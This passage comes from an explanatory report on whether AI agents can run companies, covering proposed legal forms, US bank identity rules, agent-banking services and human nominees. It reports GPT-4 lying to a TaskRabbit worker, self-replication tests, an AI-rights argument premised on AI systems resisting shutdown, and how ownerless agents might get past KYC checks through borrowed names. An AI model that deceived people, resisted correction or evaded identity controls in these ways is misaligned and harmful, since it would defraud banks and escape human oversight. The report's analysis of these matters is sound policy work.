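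The bill also provides for DAOs. It is stricter about identity than the US statutes because it would require a DAO to identify and register the people who use its tokens. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of the advocacy group Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA that this would be hard to reconcile with an industry built on anonymity. A government representative answered that anonymous DAOs could continue to operate outside the law but wouldn't get its benefits.

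The Senate was debating the bill in June, but progress stalled. On 11 August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the governing party had revived the committee debate despite criticism of the proposals. Later that month, specialists were still giving the committee conflicting opinions, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). The bill had not become law by then. The government had told CNA in July that no company had yet committed to an investment because of it.

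### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think Argentina has the right idea but left out the means of making it work. A company cannot pay for the harm its agents cause if the victim cannot tell whose agents they were. Their alternative, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", is a company that humans own and AIs run. They summarize the proposal in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

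The A-corp proposal distinguishes two problems of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI agent's action to a human who may be responsible for it, much as a bank's know-your-customer check connects an account to a person. The A-corp provides this connection by requiring its founders to disclose its beneficial owners and by publicly recording later changes of ownership.

"Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another. A human employee who commits fraud has one body and a continuous life, but an AI system can run as dozens of copies, hand part of a task to another company's model, and delete the copies that did the work. This makes it hard to identify which system is responsible, and punishing one system for what another did would not deter either of them.

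The proposal deals with this by attaching responsibility to assets. The government would give each A-corp a secret digital key that lets its holder prove it acts for the company and use the company's money and computing power. Since an agent needs these resources whatever its goals, Arbel and colleagues expect it to avoid fines and seizures. It would therefore share the key only with agents it trusted not to waste the assets or get the company into trouble. A-corps whose agents worked against each other would run out of money, and those that survived would behave more like single actors that the law could hold responsible.

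The argument about money is persuasive for an agent with lasting goals that tracks its company's position. It is weaker for an agent that handles a single task and then stops, which may lose nothing when a court fines the company months later. Competition would also favour A-corps whose agents cooperate well, but the agents in a well-organised fraud might cooperate well for a long time. The key proves that an agent can act for the company, but somebody could steal it or hand it over.

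Human ownership creates a further difficulty. If the owners can withdraw profits whenever they like, the agent has less to lose from a fine than it does in the theory. If they can't, the agent has something close to its own capital, and the humans are owners only in name.

Arbel and colleagues concede that the A-corp needs new legislation, including a public digital registry and compulsory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare. They call these demands modest, and technically they may be. But the political obstacles look greater than the cryptographic ones, because the United States has just abandoned a much simpler register of company owners.

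### Giving AI systems rights of their own

Two of the A-corp's proposers, Salib and Goldstein, went further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), proposing that some AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. These are private-law rights, not political rights such as voting. The proposal covers capable systems whose goals conflict with those of humans, and is intended to keep humans safe.

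Salib and Goldstein start from a world without such rights, in which humans can shut down or retrain an AI system at any time. The system can expect to lose everything, so it may do better to attack first. Humans know this, so they have reason to act before it does. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

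Contracts might solve the problem, whereas a promise to treat the system well would not, because humans could later profit from breaking it. Humans and the system could begin with small exchanges, such as research in return for computing power, under terms that courts would enforce. Each exchange would benefit both sides and make the next one more likely. After enough exchanges, either side would lose more from ending the trade than it could expect to gain from attacking.

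This would remove the identity requirement for contracts and property for the systems that qualified, and an agent could build up capital with no human behind it. The case for doing so is strongest while the AI system needs things that only humans can provide. If it came to own the power stations and factories it depended on, peaceful trade would be worth less to it, and the rights would have helped it reach that position. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade can benefit even very unequal parties, because the stronger one gains by concentrating on what it does best. Even so, the system might gain less from trade than it could take by force.

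Humans own the A-corp, so it provides less of this incentive for peace. But someone can be held responsible for the company, and legislatures are much more likely to accept it. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have already ruled out personhood for AI systems themselves.

### Would a lawful form help?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think that prohibiting AI-run companies would fail because the technology already exists and people will use it. They argue that a recognised legal form makes an agent's conduct visible and gives injured people a defendant with money. If the United States doesn't provide one, they expect the activity to move offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach.

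The argument about assets is the strongest of these. An ordinary LLC run by an AI agent may have nothing to pay a judgment with, whereas an AIC would have to hold a minimum amount in cash. Whether that is an improvement depends on the amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State. A $10,000 minimum would cover only 1% of a $1 million debt to a supplier.

Critics think owners would get too much in return. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the most likely outcome was an overly generous shield with no good policy reason for it, TechRadar reports. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the aim is to define where liability falls,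 not to avoid it.

Both descriptions fit the draft. It would make an owner's liability depend on whether the company had enough capital, instead of on a court's less predictable decision. A careful owner could then more easily predict what an accident might cost. That helps honest businesses, but it also makes it safer for owners to release an agent that might do far more damage than the required capital could cover. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, since an insurer would charge more for a dangerous agent, but the draft only permits insurance.

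Recent incidents make the possible damage hard to estimate. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind Delaware's bill, told WHYY that such cases involve technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware's is a legal sandbox with rules and a time limit. The two do differ, but the legal sandbox relies on the owner being able to stop the agent, and those incidents cast doubt on that ability. Norm Ai executives acknowledge in background material that the behaviour of AI agents may not be fully predictable.

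The claim about flight offshore is harder to support. Some businesses might choose Delaware over the Marshall Islands for its courts and reputation, and the state would then know more about them than it does now. But these are mostly businesses with a known owner and ample money. Someone who wanted an AI agent to operate anonymously would be unlikely to submit their criminal convictions, testing plan and proof of capital to a committee that includes the Attorney General, and an agent with no owner couldn't apply.

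A new legal form could affect such agents only indirectly, by changing what others expect of them. If most legitimate AI-run businesses had a registration number, suppliers and banks might start to refuse agents without one. Arbel and colleagues rely on this market pressure, which is plausible where a business wants to be able to sue. A hosting company that is paid in advance has much less reason to ask for a registration number.

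## Identity checks at banks

Federal law requires US banks to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which they identify their customers and verify that they are who they claim to be. For a company, the check extends to the people behind it. An AI agent that already had a company and a tax number would probably find this the hardest requirement to meet.

### Opening a business account

Before opening an account for an LLC, a bank must obtain the LLC's name, its taxpayer number and the address of an office or other physical location, according to the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. If the LLC has applied for a taxpayer number but not yet received it, the bank may open the account and collect the number later. Since June 2025, banks have been able to get the number from a third party instead of from the customer.

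The bank must verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It needs a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, but it doesn't have to be certain. For an individual, it typically looks at a passport or driving licence. For a company, it may look at certified articles of incorporation or a business licence, or compare the applicant's details with a public database.

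Each bank writes its own procedures to suit its size, customers and risks, so one bank may accept an applicant that another turns away. For customers the bank can't verify, the procedures must also set out when to refuse to open an account, what the customer can do with an account while the bank is still checking their identity, when to close the account, and when to report the matter to the authorities.

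An LLC run by software could pass this part of the check, since it has a state certificate and a tax number like any other LLC. Until 2018, that might have been enough. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explained that banks did not have to know which individuals owned or controlled their corporate customers, so criminals could use companies to access the financial system anonymously. It introduced the customer due diligence (CDD) rule and gave banks until May 2018 to comply.

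Banks also compare customers with the sanctions lists kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. A US bank generally can't deal with anyone on the main list, or with a company in which listed persons together own half or more. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, says that customers exempt from the CDD rule are still subject to sanctions rules. Screening can stop a listed person from using an AI-run company, but it wouldn't reveal that software runs the business, because it compares names.

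### Naming the owners and a person in control

The CDD rule has two parts. One covers anyone who owns 25% or more of a company, and the other covers the individual who runs it, often called the control person.

Ownership through other companies counts towards the 25%. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) gives an example in which companies A and B each own half of the customer. The customer must name Allan, who owns 60% of A and therefore 30% of the customer. It must also name Betty, whose 40% of A and third of B give her about 36.7% (20% plus 16.7%). It doesn't have to name Carl or Diane, who each own a third of B and therefore only about 16.7% of the customer.

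FinCEN expects the control person to be a high-level official who is responsible for running the organisation and has access to information about its day-to-day operations. Chief executives, treasurers and managing members normally qualify. A company may not name a nominee.

The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number or, for a foreigner, a passport number or similar identifier. The individual who opens the account normally certifies that these details are accurate to the best of their knowledge. That individual can be an employee who is neither an owner nor the control person, but must be human.

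The bank then verifies that the people named are real, although it can be less strict than with an individual customer. If the person isn't present, it may accept a photocopy of a driving licence, which the rules for individual customers don't allow. This leniency is odd, because the control person may be the only human connected with an AI-run company.

The rule exempts a few kinds of account, including some equipment loans in which the bank pays the supplier directly. The company can't use such an account to pay others or receive money from them, so it can't replace an ordinary bank account.

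FinCEN's proposal of November 2026 would leave both parts of the rule in place. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) reports that comments are due by 19 January 2027 and that a final rule would take effect 90 days after publication. Under the proposal, banks could no longer accept an ITIN as a beneficial owner's identifying number, so a foreigner without a Social Security number would need a passport or another qualifying government document. Banks could collect information about owners from third parties, but they couldn't complete the whole check from databases because an individual would still have to certify the information when the company opened its first account (National Law Review).

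### A company with no owner to name

Bayern's memberless LLC would satisfy the ownership part of the rule. The eCFR text refers to each individual, "if any", who owns at least 25%, so the applicant could truthfully answer that there are none. An applicant for two LLCs that own each other could give the same answer, because tracing their ownership never leads to a human. Both arrangements would still need a control person.

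| Customer | Owners to name | Control person |
|---|---|---|
| LLC whose only owner runs it | The owner | One individual, who may be the owner |
| LLC with five equal owners | None, since each owns 20% | One individual |
| Nonprofit corporation | None | One individual |
| LLC with no members, run by a program | None | One individual, but there may be nobody to name |
| Two LLCs that own each other, run by a program | None | One individual for each LLC, but there may be nobody to name |

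Nonprofit corporations are the closest existing parallel to a memberless LLC. FinCEN excuses them from naming owners because they generally have none, but it still requires them to name a control person. A memberless LLC would have little basis for seeking more lenient treatment.

Putting another company in charge, as LLC law allows, wouldn't avoid the identity check either. Under FinCEN's guidance on investment funds, if a company manages the fund, the bank must identify an individual who controls, manages or directs that company. The guidance covers only funds, but the rule's requirement for "a single individual" suggests the same result for other customers.

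The CDD rule doesn't cover unincorporated associations, which may include some unregistered DAOs. FinCEN's reasoning is that an association isn't legally separate from its members, so it doesn't inherently hide their identities. This reasoning applies less well to a DAO with thousands of anonymous token holders. Even so, when an individual opens an account for a group that isn't a legal person, the bank treats that individual as its customer, so a human still has to provide identification.

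Whether an AI-run company can answer truthfully depends on how much authority a human has kept. If a human manager receives reports on the business and can overrule the program, the company can probably name that manager, even if the program makes most of the daily decisions. The rule concerns responsibility for running the company, and human executives also delegate most decisions.

If the operating agreement leaves everything to the program, the company can't truthfully name an individual who directs it. The lawyer on retainer and the registered agent don't direct the company, and the founder stopped doing so on withdrawing. The bank therefore couldn't open an ordinary account without breaking the rule. The company could appoint a human manager with real powers, but it would then give up the independence from humans that was the reason for having no members.

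A false answer can be a serious crime. It is a federal offence to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's action on "any application", and the maximum sentence is 30 years in prison. Prosecutors mainly use this law for loans. A scheme to obtain a bank's property by deception can also be bank fraud, which has the same maximum sentence. An employee who wrongly believes that the founder still runs the company hasn't knowingly lied by naming the founder as control person.

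These penalties can only deter the humans who help an AI agent. If an agent made up a control person and submitted the application without help, there might be nobody to prosecute, and the bank would have to detect the lie itself.

### International and European rules

Under the FATF's international standard, a bank first looks for the humans who ultimately own a controlling share of the company. If ownership doesn't settle who is in control, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means, and if it finds nobody, it identifies a senior manager. The US rule instead requires a control person in every case. The difference hardly matters for a memberless LLC, because the senior manager must also be a human. A bank that can't complete the FATF checks should refuse the account or end the relationship.

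The European Union's version is a regulation that is due to apply directly in all member states from 10 July 2027. Under it, anyone with at least 25% of a company counts as a beneficial owner. If a bank has tried every possible means and found no beneficial owner, it must record this and verify the identity of all the company's senior managing officials, whereas a US bank has to verify only one.

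The regulation will also require banks to update their records on high-risk customers at least once a year and on others at least every five years. FinCEN doesn't require routine updates of ownership information. A European bank would therefore be more likely than a US bank to find out if the only human manager of an AI-run company died, though it might take several years.

### How banks treat risky customers

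The best-known test of banks' compliance examines whether a company can get a bank account without revealing its owner. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020), who had earlier asked formation firms for untraceable companies, describe their plan for the test in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*. They planned to legally form shell companies, which have no real business, rather than invent customers, and to email banks on the companies' behalf to ask for accounts. They would then record whether each bank was willing to open an account and which identity documents it wanted.

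The dozen companies sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 internationally connected banks, according to *Global Experiment*, a summary of the article that the researchers eventually published. The companies were associated with countries with different risks of corruption, terrorism and tax evasion, and the emails mentioned different amounts of expected revenue. The researchers assigned these features at random so they could measure how banks responded to each one.

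The risk signals had a detectable but small effect on the banks, and the promise of more revenue had no measurable effect. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that banks may be following habits and standard procedures instead of assessing each customer.

The international rules require banks to examine risky customers more closely, so a weak response to risk is a sign of poor compliance. But it doesn't show how strict banks are overall, because a bank that demanded a certified passport from every applicant would be as unresponsive to risk as one that never asked for identification. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, concluded that banks "continue to turn a blind eye" to customers who may be high-risk, but the small effect of the risk signals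 isn't enough on its own to support that.

As in the earlier study, an emailed offer is weaker evidence than an open account. The researchers recognised this and planned to open some of the accounts, transfer money between them, and send someone with law enforcement experience to make enquiries in person in seven financial centres.

The 2020 plan cites a 2011 review by the UK's financial regulator, which found that a third of banks didn't establish who really owned a corporate account even when the risk of money laundering was very high. The review predates the current US rule and most of today's checking software, so it is a poor guide to what banks do now.

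If banks do follow fixed routines, a bank would probably ask an AI-run company for a control person, as it asks every company, and the promise of large deposits wouldn't persuade the bank to make an exception. But bank staff following the same routine could easily fail to notice that the named control person has nothing to do with the business.

### AI-generated documents and faces

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that AI models struggled to pass KYC checks. It tested five models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, published in April 2025. The tasks measure skills that an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without human help, including obtaining money and computing power. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions were counted.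 The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These rates combine many skills, so they don't measure how often AI systems pass identity checks. The institute also ran the tests in simplified environments, without a real bank's fraud department.

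Criminals have been using AI to deceive banks. In November 2024, FinCEN warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, meaning realistic images, video or audio made with AI. Some showed forged identity documents. It said criminals had opened accounts using identities apparently created with AI, and had laundered money from other frauds through those accounts. In April 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years.

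Barr's figure counts attacks, so it doesn't show how many succeeded. The overall scale of identity fraud is better documented. FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the reports it received for 2021, or 42%, involved some misuse of identity and described $212 billion in suspicious activity. Most of this was ordinary impersonation and stolen credentials, and it happened before image generators were widely available, so AI has made an existing weakness easier to exploit.

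A realistic picture of a driving licence isn't enough if the bank also checks the details against official records. The US Social Security Administration runs a service that tells banks, with the customer's consent, whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match its files. A completely invented person should fail this check. Someone using a stolen identity may pass, but the victim may notice and complain. Banks have fewer records to consult about a control person who lives abroad.

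### After the account opens

FinCEN requires banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship and, after opening an account, to keep monitoring it for suspicious transactions. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* reports that changes proposed in April 2026 would keep this duty for banks, although FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction.

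Suppose the cloud storage LLC told its bank to expect about $20,000 a month from small business customers, but several months later it receives $400,000 from companies abroad and transfers it out the same day. The bank's software would probably flag the payments, and an employee might call the control person to ask about them. Answering would be hard if the control person were invented, and a real person who only lent their name may not know what the company sells.

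If the explanation is unconvincing, the bank can restrict or close the account. It must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, and it isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million such reports from all kinds of financial firms in the 2023 fiscal year, so most are unlikely to lead to an investigation. But a bank can usually close an account under its own terms, without waiting for an investigation or proving anything in court.

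Monitoring can also expose false documents that the bank missed when it opened the account. FinCEN noted in a 2024 warning that banks had detected some deepfakes when they reviewed accounts that already showed suspicious activity. Even if an agent's application convinced the bank, the agent would have to keep up the deception for as long as it used the account.

Even a small monthly risk of closure makes an account unlikely to last for many years. With a hypothetical 2% chance of being closed each month, an account would have about a 78% chance of lasting one year and a 30% chance of lasting five. The real risk would depend on the bank and on how the company behaved. The risk of closure would matter more to an agent trying to build up capital over many years than to a criminal who needs an account for a week.

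Monitoring is much less effective against an AI-run company that behaves normally. Banks look for signs of crime, and collecting subscriptions and paying for servers doesn't look criminal. Payments made at night are weak evidence that no human runs the company, since businesses with human managers also automate their payments. A human manager's death or departure may also go unnoticed, because FinCEN doesn't require a bank to update its ownership records unless the bank learns something that affects the customer's risk. If the bank does learn that the control person has gone, it has to identify a new one, and a company without humans faces the same obstacle as when it applied.

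A bank that closes an account usually returns the balance, for instance by sending the company a cheque, but the company then needs another bank at which to deposit it. In the meantime, it can't pay its bills from the closed account. If one of those bills is for the agent's servers, the hosting provider might switch the agent off before the company finds another bank.

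## People who lend an AI agent their name

An AI-run company can meet most of the requirements described so far if a human agrees to appear on its forms. The human passes the identity check, and the agent makes the decisions after that. This can be done openly, as when a founder forms a company in their own name and leaves the daily work to an agent. It is deceptive if the person named as controlling the company doesn't control anything, even though the agent might do the same work in both cases.

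### Manfred's company

ClawBank, a small American business that sets up companies, bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had founded a company. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred applied for a tax number on the IRS website and received it within seconds, then opened an insured bank account in the company's name and created a wallet. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, adds that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers.

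ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation" (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*). The news site CoinDesk reported the announcement, but Unchained, which also covers cryptocurrency, says the claim of being first is ClawBank's own.

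How independent Manfred was depends on who signed the state filing as organiser, who was the responsible party on the tax application and which individual the bank identified. ClawBank states that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required", but this wording, which BlockEden.xyz calls "studiously ambiguous", doesn't show who filled any of these roles.

ClawBank is based in Kent, Ohio, and *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* places two of its agents' companies in the same state. If Manfred's company is also an Ohio LLC, it needed an organiser with legal standing, because Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute the founding document. The company's registered agent must also sign an acceptance. Conder could have been the organiser, and so could his own company, since a company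 is a legal person. That might explain why BlockEden.xyz reports that no human signed, while the article on the Ricardian contract describes a human taking part "only at the original filing step".

Manfred can't have had the personal taxpayer number that the IRS website requires to apply for an EIN. If the EIN really arrived within seconds, a human's number was almost certainly on the form. According to BlockEden.xyz, either a human was the responsible party and Manfred was not officially in control, or the form was inaccurate.

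The bank had to identify an individual too, and Manfred has no passport or driving licence. The account's federal insurance doesn't show who runs the company, because it protects deposits if the bank fails, whoever is in charge. More than a year earlier, FinCEN had exempted US companies from the Corporate Transparency Act's requirement to report a human, although BlockEden.xyz also suggests that the requirement would apply to this company.

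A human or a company most likely lent its legal standing, and Manfred filled in the forms. The agent apparently got through a state registry, a tax office and a bank in sequence, each with its own forms, which is still an achievement. But a competent office assistant could do the same work, and doing it would not make the assistant the company's owner. Griffin similarly concludes that US law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities.

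In June, ClawBank announced that two of its agents had made a contract with each other. They agreed on the price, deadline and acceptance terms for a logo, signed electronically, and linked the document to a smart contract that would release the payment. Lawyers and programmers call this a Ricardian contract, a contract that both a court and a computer can read. Unchained quotes Conder as saying that the deal wasn't scripted and that he gave the agents one goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something."

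Conder decided that the agents would trade, and the agents evidently chose what to trade. The parties to the contract were the two companies. If one broke it, the other could sue, and each would need a human to testify on its behalf. The contract is therefore an example of software acting for legal persons, which the law already allowed.

### How Meow divides the work

Meow, a San Francisco financial technology company, has been much clearer about the human's role. It launched banking for AI agents in April 2026 and added company formation on 28 May. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) presents the service as a single conversation in which an agent forms a company, opens its account, issues a card and sends an invoice.

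In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Crawford (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude to set up a business. Claude asked him what type of company he wanted, in which state, under what name and with which beneficial owner. He then proved his identity on his phone by giving Plaid, an identity-checking company, his Social Security number, driving licence and a selfie. Plaid told Claude that he had passed but did not share these details with it. Claude filed the Delaware certificate, applied for the EIN and completed the bank application. A partner bank reviewed the application before opening the account.

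Crawford calls the identity check the only step that needed a human, but he also answered the questions about where the company's money came from. For the invoice, he supplied the customer, amount and description, and the recipient was a friend who had agreed to receive it. The demonstration was made for Meow's own website, so it is good evidence of what the service does when everything goes smoothly, but not of how often the bank turns applicants away.

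Archetype, an investor with every reason to promote the product, says in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) that the agent isn't the legal account holder and that US banking law will continue to require a human or a verified company. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* also explains that a bank needs to verify "the humans controlling the account". Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* instead describes the requirement for a human as a lock that "just came off". It reports that an agent can complete the identity checks itself, but Crawford's agent only started the check and waited for the result.

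The owner also keeps control after the account opens. By default, the agent can't move money on its own. The owner decides whether to allow wire transfers, sets daily and per-payment limits, and can cancel the agent's authority with one click. Someone with these powers could truthfully tell a bank that they control the company, even if they rarely use those powers.

Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, recommends a separate company for every agent that earns money. The operator's parent company would wholly own each LLC, collect its revenue and send back working capital. Crawford's reasons include simpler accounts and limited liability, but the main one is that a hijacked or faulty agent could spend only its own LLC's balance. This is nearly the opposite of letting agents accumulate capital, because it keeps as little money as possible within each agent's reach.

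He estimates that each company takes about 15 minutes to set up, so the IRS's limit of one EIN per responsible party per day would slow an operator with many agents more than the setup itself. One willing person could still put their name to hundreds of companies a year.

### Sponsors and borrowers

In Meow's service, the human decides to start a business, but Labasky's *Clawprint* describes a way for an agent to start one. The agent submits a business name, a purpose and the email address of a sponsor, who must be a US citizen or resident with a Social Security number. The sponsor proves their identity once, by email, and becomes the legal owner of a Wyoming LLC whose operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. Formation costs about $150. The online marketplace that lists Clawprint has flagged it as suspicious, and there is no sign that anyone has formed a company with it.

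Labasky's design shows how easily open sponsorship could become sponsorship without oversight. Labasky expects the sponsor to oversee the agent, but the paperwork is the same for a sponsor who clicks on one email and never checks on the agent again.

Bank of Bots, an American company, has gone beyond bank accounts to lending. According to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*, an agent applied for a loan after its human operator had passed a KYC check, then signed the loan with its own digital key and received the money in a cryptocurrency wallet. The company calls this the first loan issued to an AI agent. It assessed the agent's record of past payments, which is a sensible way to predict repayment. But the agent cannot legally owe the debt, so if it didn't repay, the lender would have to claim against the operator, if the contract allowed it, or write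 off the loan.

| Service | What the agent does | What a human does |
|---|---|---|
| ClawBank (Manfred) | Completes the state, tax and bank forms, by the company's account | Not disclosed |
| Meow | Completes the forms, then makes payments within limits | Owns the company, proves identity and sets the limits |
| Clawprint | Requests the company and runs it | Owns the company, proves identity and is supposed to oversee it |
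| Bank of Bots | Applies for the loan, signs it and manages repayment | Proves identity |

### When lending a name becomes a crime

People often hold property for others lawfully. Most shares in American public companies are registered to Cede & Co., a nominee for the central securities depository, while brokers record which investors own them. A parent company may also appoint one of its employees as a director of a subsidiary. In England, such a director must still exercise independent judgment and owes duties to the subsidiary as well as to the employer.

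Concealment becomes criminal when somebody lies to an official or a bank about who is in control, or knowingly helps to hide criminal money. A nominee may sign an LLC's state filing, for example, but commits an offence by knowingly making a false claim to the IRS, on the tax application, to be the responsible party. This is an offence even if the agent earns its money legally, for instance by selling useful software.

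Since 2022 the FATF has asked countries to adopt measures such as licensing nominee directors and shareholders, or making them disclose their status and the identity of whoever instructs them. The FATF's definition of the instructing party covers individuals and legal persons, so a nominee for an AI agent with no owner would have nobody to disclose. The nominee could at best tell the registry that the instructions come from a program. English law has a similar gap. It treats a person whose instructions a board habitually follows as a "shadow director" with a director's duties, but this doesn't cover software, because software isn't a person.

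The nominee also takes on the company's taxes. As Crawford notes, the US by default taxes the owner of a single-member LLC, rather than the LLC itself, on the company's profits. If an agent's company made a $100,000 profit in a year, the nominee would owe income tax on all of it, including money the agent reinvested and the nominee never saw. If the agent didn't cover the tax, the nominee would have an urgent reason to take the money or confess.

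### Front men and money mules

In 2018 the FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, examined 106 cases in which criminals had hidden who owned a company or its assets. Nominees appeared in a large majority of them, often as informal "front men" such as relatives or associates. The cases are good evidence that hidden nominees are a standard tool of financial crime, but they can't be used to estimate what share of companies have one, because governments chose them from cases they had already uncovered.

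There is more evidence about money mules, who receive criminal money in a personal or business account and pass it on, usually for a small cut. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced in 2023 that an international operation had identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules per recruiter. Police made 1,013 arrests. It evidently isn't very hard to find people who will lend a bank account, and most of those the police identify don't go to jail.

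Banks catch many more money mules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 25 firms and found that they had dropped about 194,000 customers as suspected mules between January 2022 and September 2023. The firms reported only 37% of them to the national fraud database, which may have made it easier for the rest to open accounts elsewhere.

These figures probably overstate the danger for someone who fronts an honest AI-run business. Banks notice mules largely because victims report the stolen money. A company that sells subscriptions to satisfied customers has no such victims, so the bank would have to notice that the person on its forms doesn't run the business, which is much harder.

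### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of programmers in remote jobs with foreign companies, using false or borrowed identities, to earn money for the state. An employer who deals with such a worker entirely online gets code, messages and a name with plausible documents. An AI agent could supply most of that, so the US prosecutions over this scheme are a useful guide to what happens when someone who can't pass an identity check does good work under another person's name.

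In one of the largest cases, Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, received laptops that employers sent for new staff and kept them running at her home so that workers abroad could connect and appear to be in the United States. She also handled wages. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. It ran for about three years before the FBI searched her house in October 2023 and found more than 90 laptops. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

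Three Americans who pleaded guilty in November 2025 are closer to nominees, because they lent their own names. Workers abroad applied for jobs under those names, and the men kept the employers' laptops at home. Two of them took drug tests on the workers' behalf. Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, and the three men kept at least $59,000, a little under 5%. One of them, then a serving soldier, received most of that $59,000.

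In another case, prosecutors in Massachusetts said in June 2025 that two New Jersey men had also set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts to make the overseas workers seem to belong to American businesses. The scheme brought in more than $5 million from over 100 employers, and the helpers in the United States received at least $696,000, about 14% of the total. The higher share may reflect the extra work and risk of running companies and accounts, though three cases are too few to establish a typical share.

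The employers' identity checks did not reliably stop these workers. KnowBe4, a security training firm, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, and found out when its software detected malware on the laptop it had sent him. Other evidence built up slowly in tax records, because employers reported wages for people who had never worked for them. The laptops were the schemes' greatest weakness because they had to sit in somebody's house, where a single search could connect dozens of employers. Since companies send laptops to remote staff, an AI agent posing as an employee would often need a human helper to keep the laptop.

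The cases are strong evidence that people will lend their names for little money to someone they have never met. They are weaker evidence about whether helpers can be trusted with capital, because wages arrived every few weeks and most of the money soon went abroad, so no American helper had to be trusted with a large sum for long. The workers also had a government's support, while an agent with no owner would have to recruit and manage its helpers alone.

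### Agents that hire people

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had poor eyesight. A researcher helped the model use the website, so the test is better evidence that it would deceive a worker than that it could hire one unaided.

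Some businesses now use AI agents to hire people. An agent called Luna recruits the staff at Andon Market, though the company behind the shop is legally responsible for their wages. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents advertise paid tasks directly. A WIRED reporter who offered his services there that month found mainly requests to promote AI companies, and earned nothing.

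An agent with money could probably find someone to collect a parcel or attend a meeting, but lending a name is a much longer commitment. A nominee stays on the tax office's records for years and may have to explain the business to a bank. There is no publicly known case of an agent without an owner recruiting a nominee.

### The nominee owns the company

Suppose an agent persuades Dana to form an LLC as its only member. Under the operating agreement, the agent makes all decisions, and Dana receives $500 a month. After three years the company has $200,000 in the bank. Dana can tell the bank to cancel the agent's access, rewrite the operating agreement and pay herself the whole balance.

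If Dana were fronting for a human, that person could sue her for breaking their agreement, or argue that she had held the company on trust for them. A court might refuse to help if the arrangement was a fraud, but the threat of a lawsuit would give her some reason to keep the agreement. An agent can't sue, and it can't be the beneficiary of an ordinary trust, because a beneficiary must be able to hold rights. The LLC could sue Dana in its own name, but as its only member she would decide whether it did.

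Many US states allow a partial remedy, which is to leave money in trust for a purpose, such as looking after a dog, instead of for a beneficiary. Lawmakers designed these trusts largely for pets and graves. If the trustee misuses the money, somebody else can go to court. Under the model law that many states have adopted, a trust for a noncharitable purpose other than animal care can last up to 21 years. A founder might try to set one up to keep an AI system running. Even if a court accepted this purpose, the agent would depend on one human or company to hold the money and another to enforce the terms, and a court could return any money the purpose didn't require.

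Dana's loyalty wouldn't fully protect the agent either. If she died, the company would pass to her heirs, who might never have heard of it. If she went bankrupt, her creditors could pursue her interest in it, and a divorce court might count it among her assets. Legally, these people would be claiming Dana's property, and the agent would have no standing to object.

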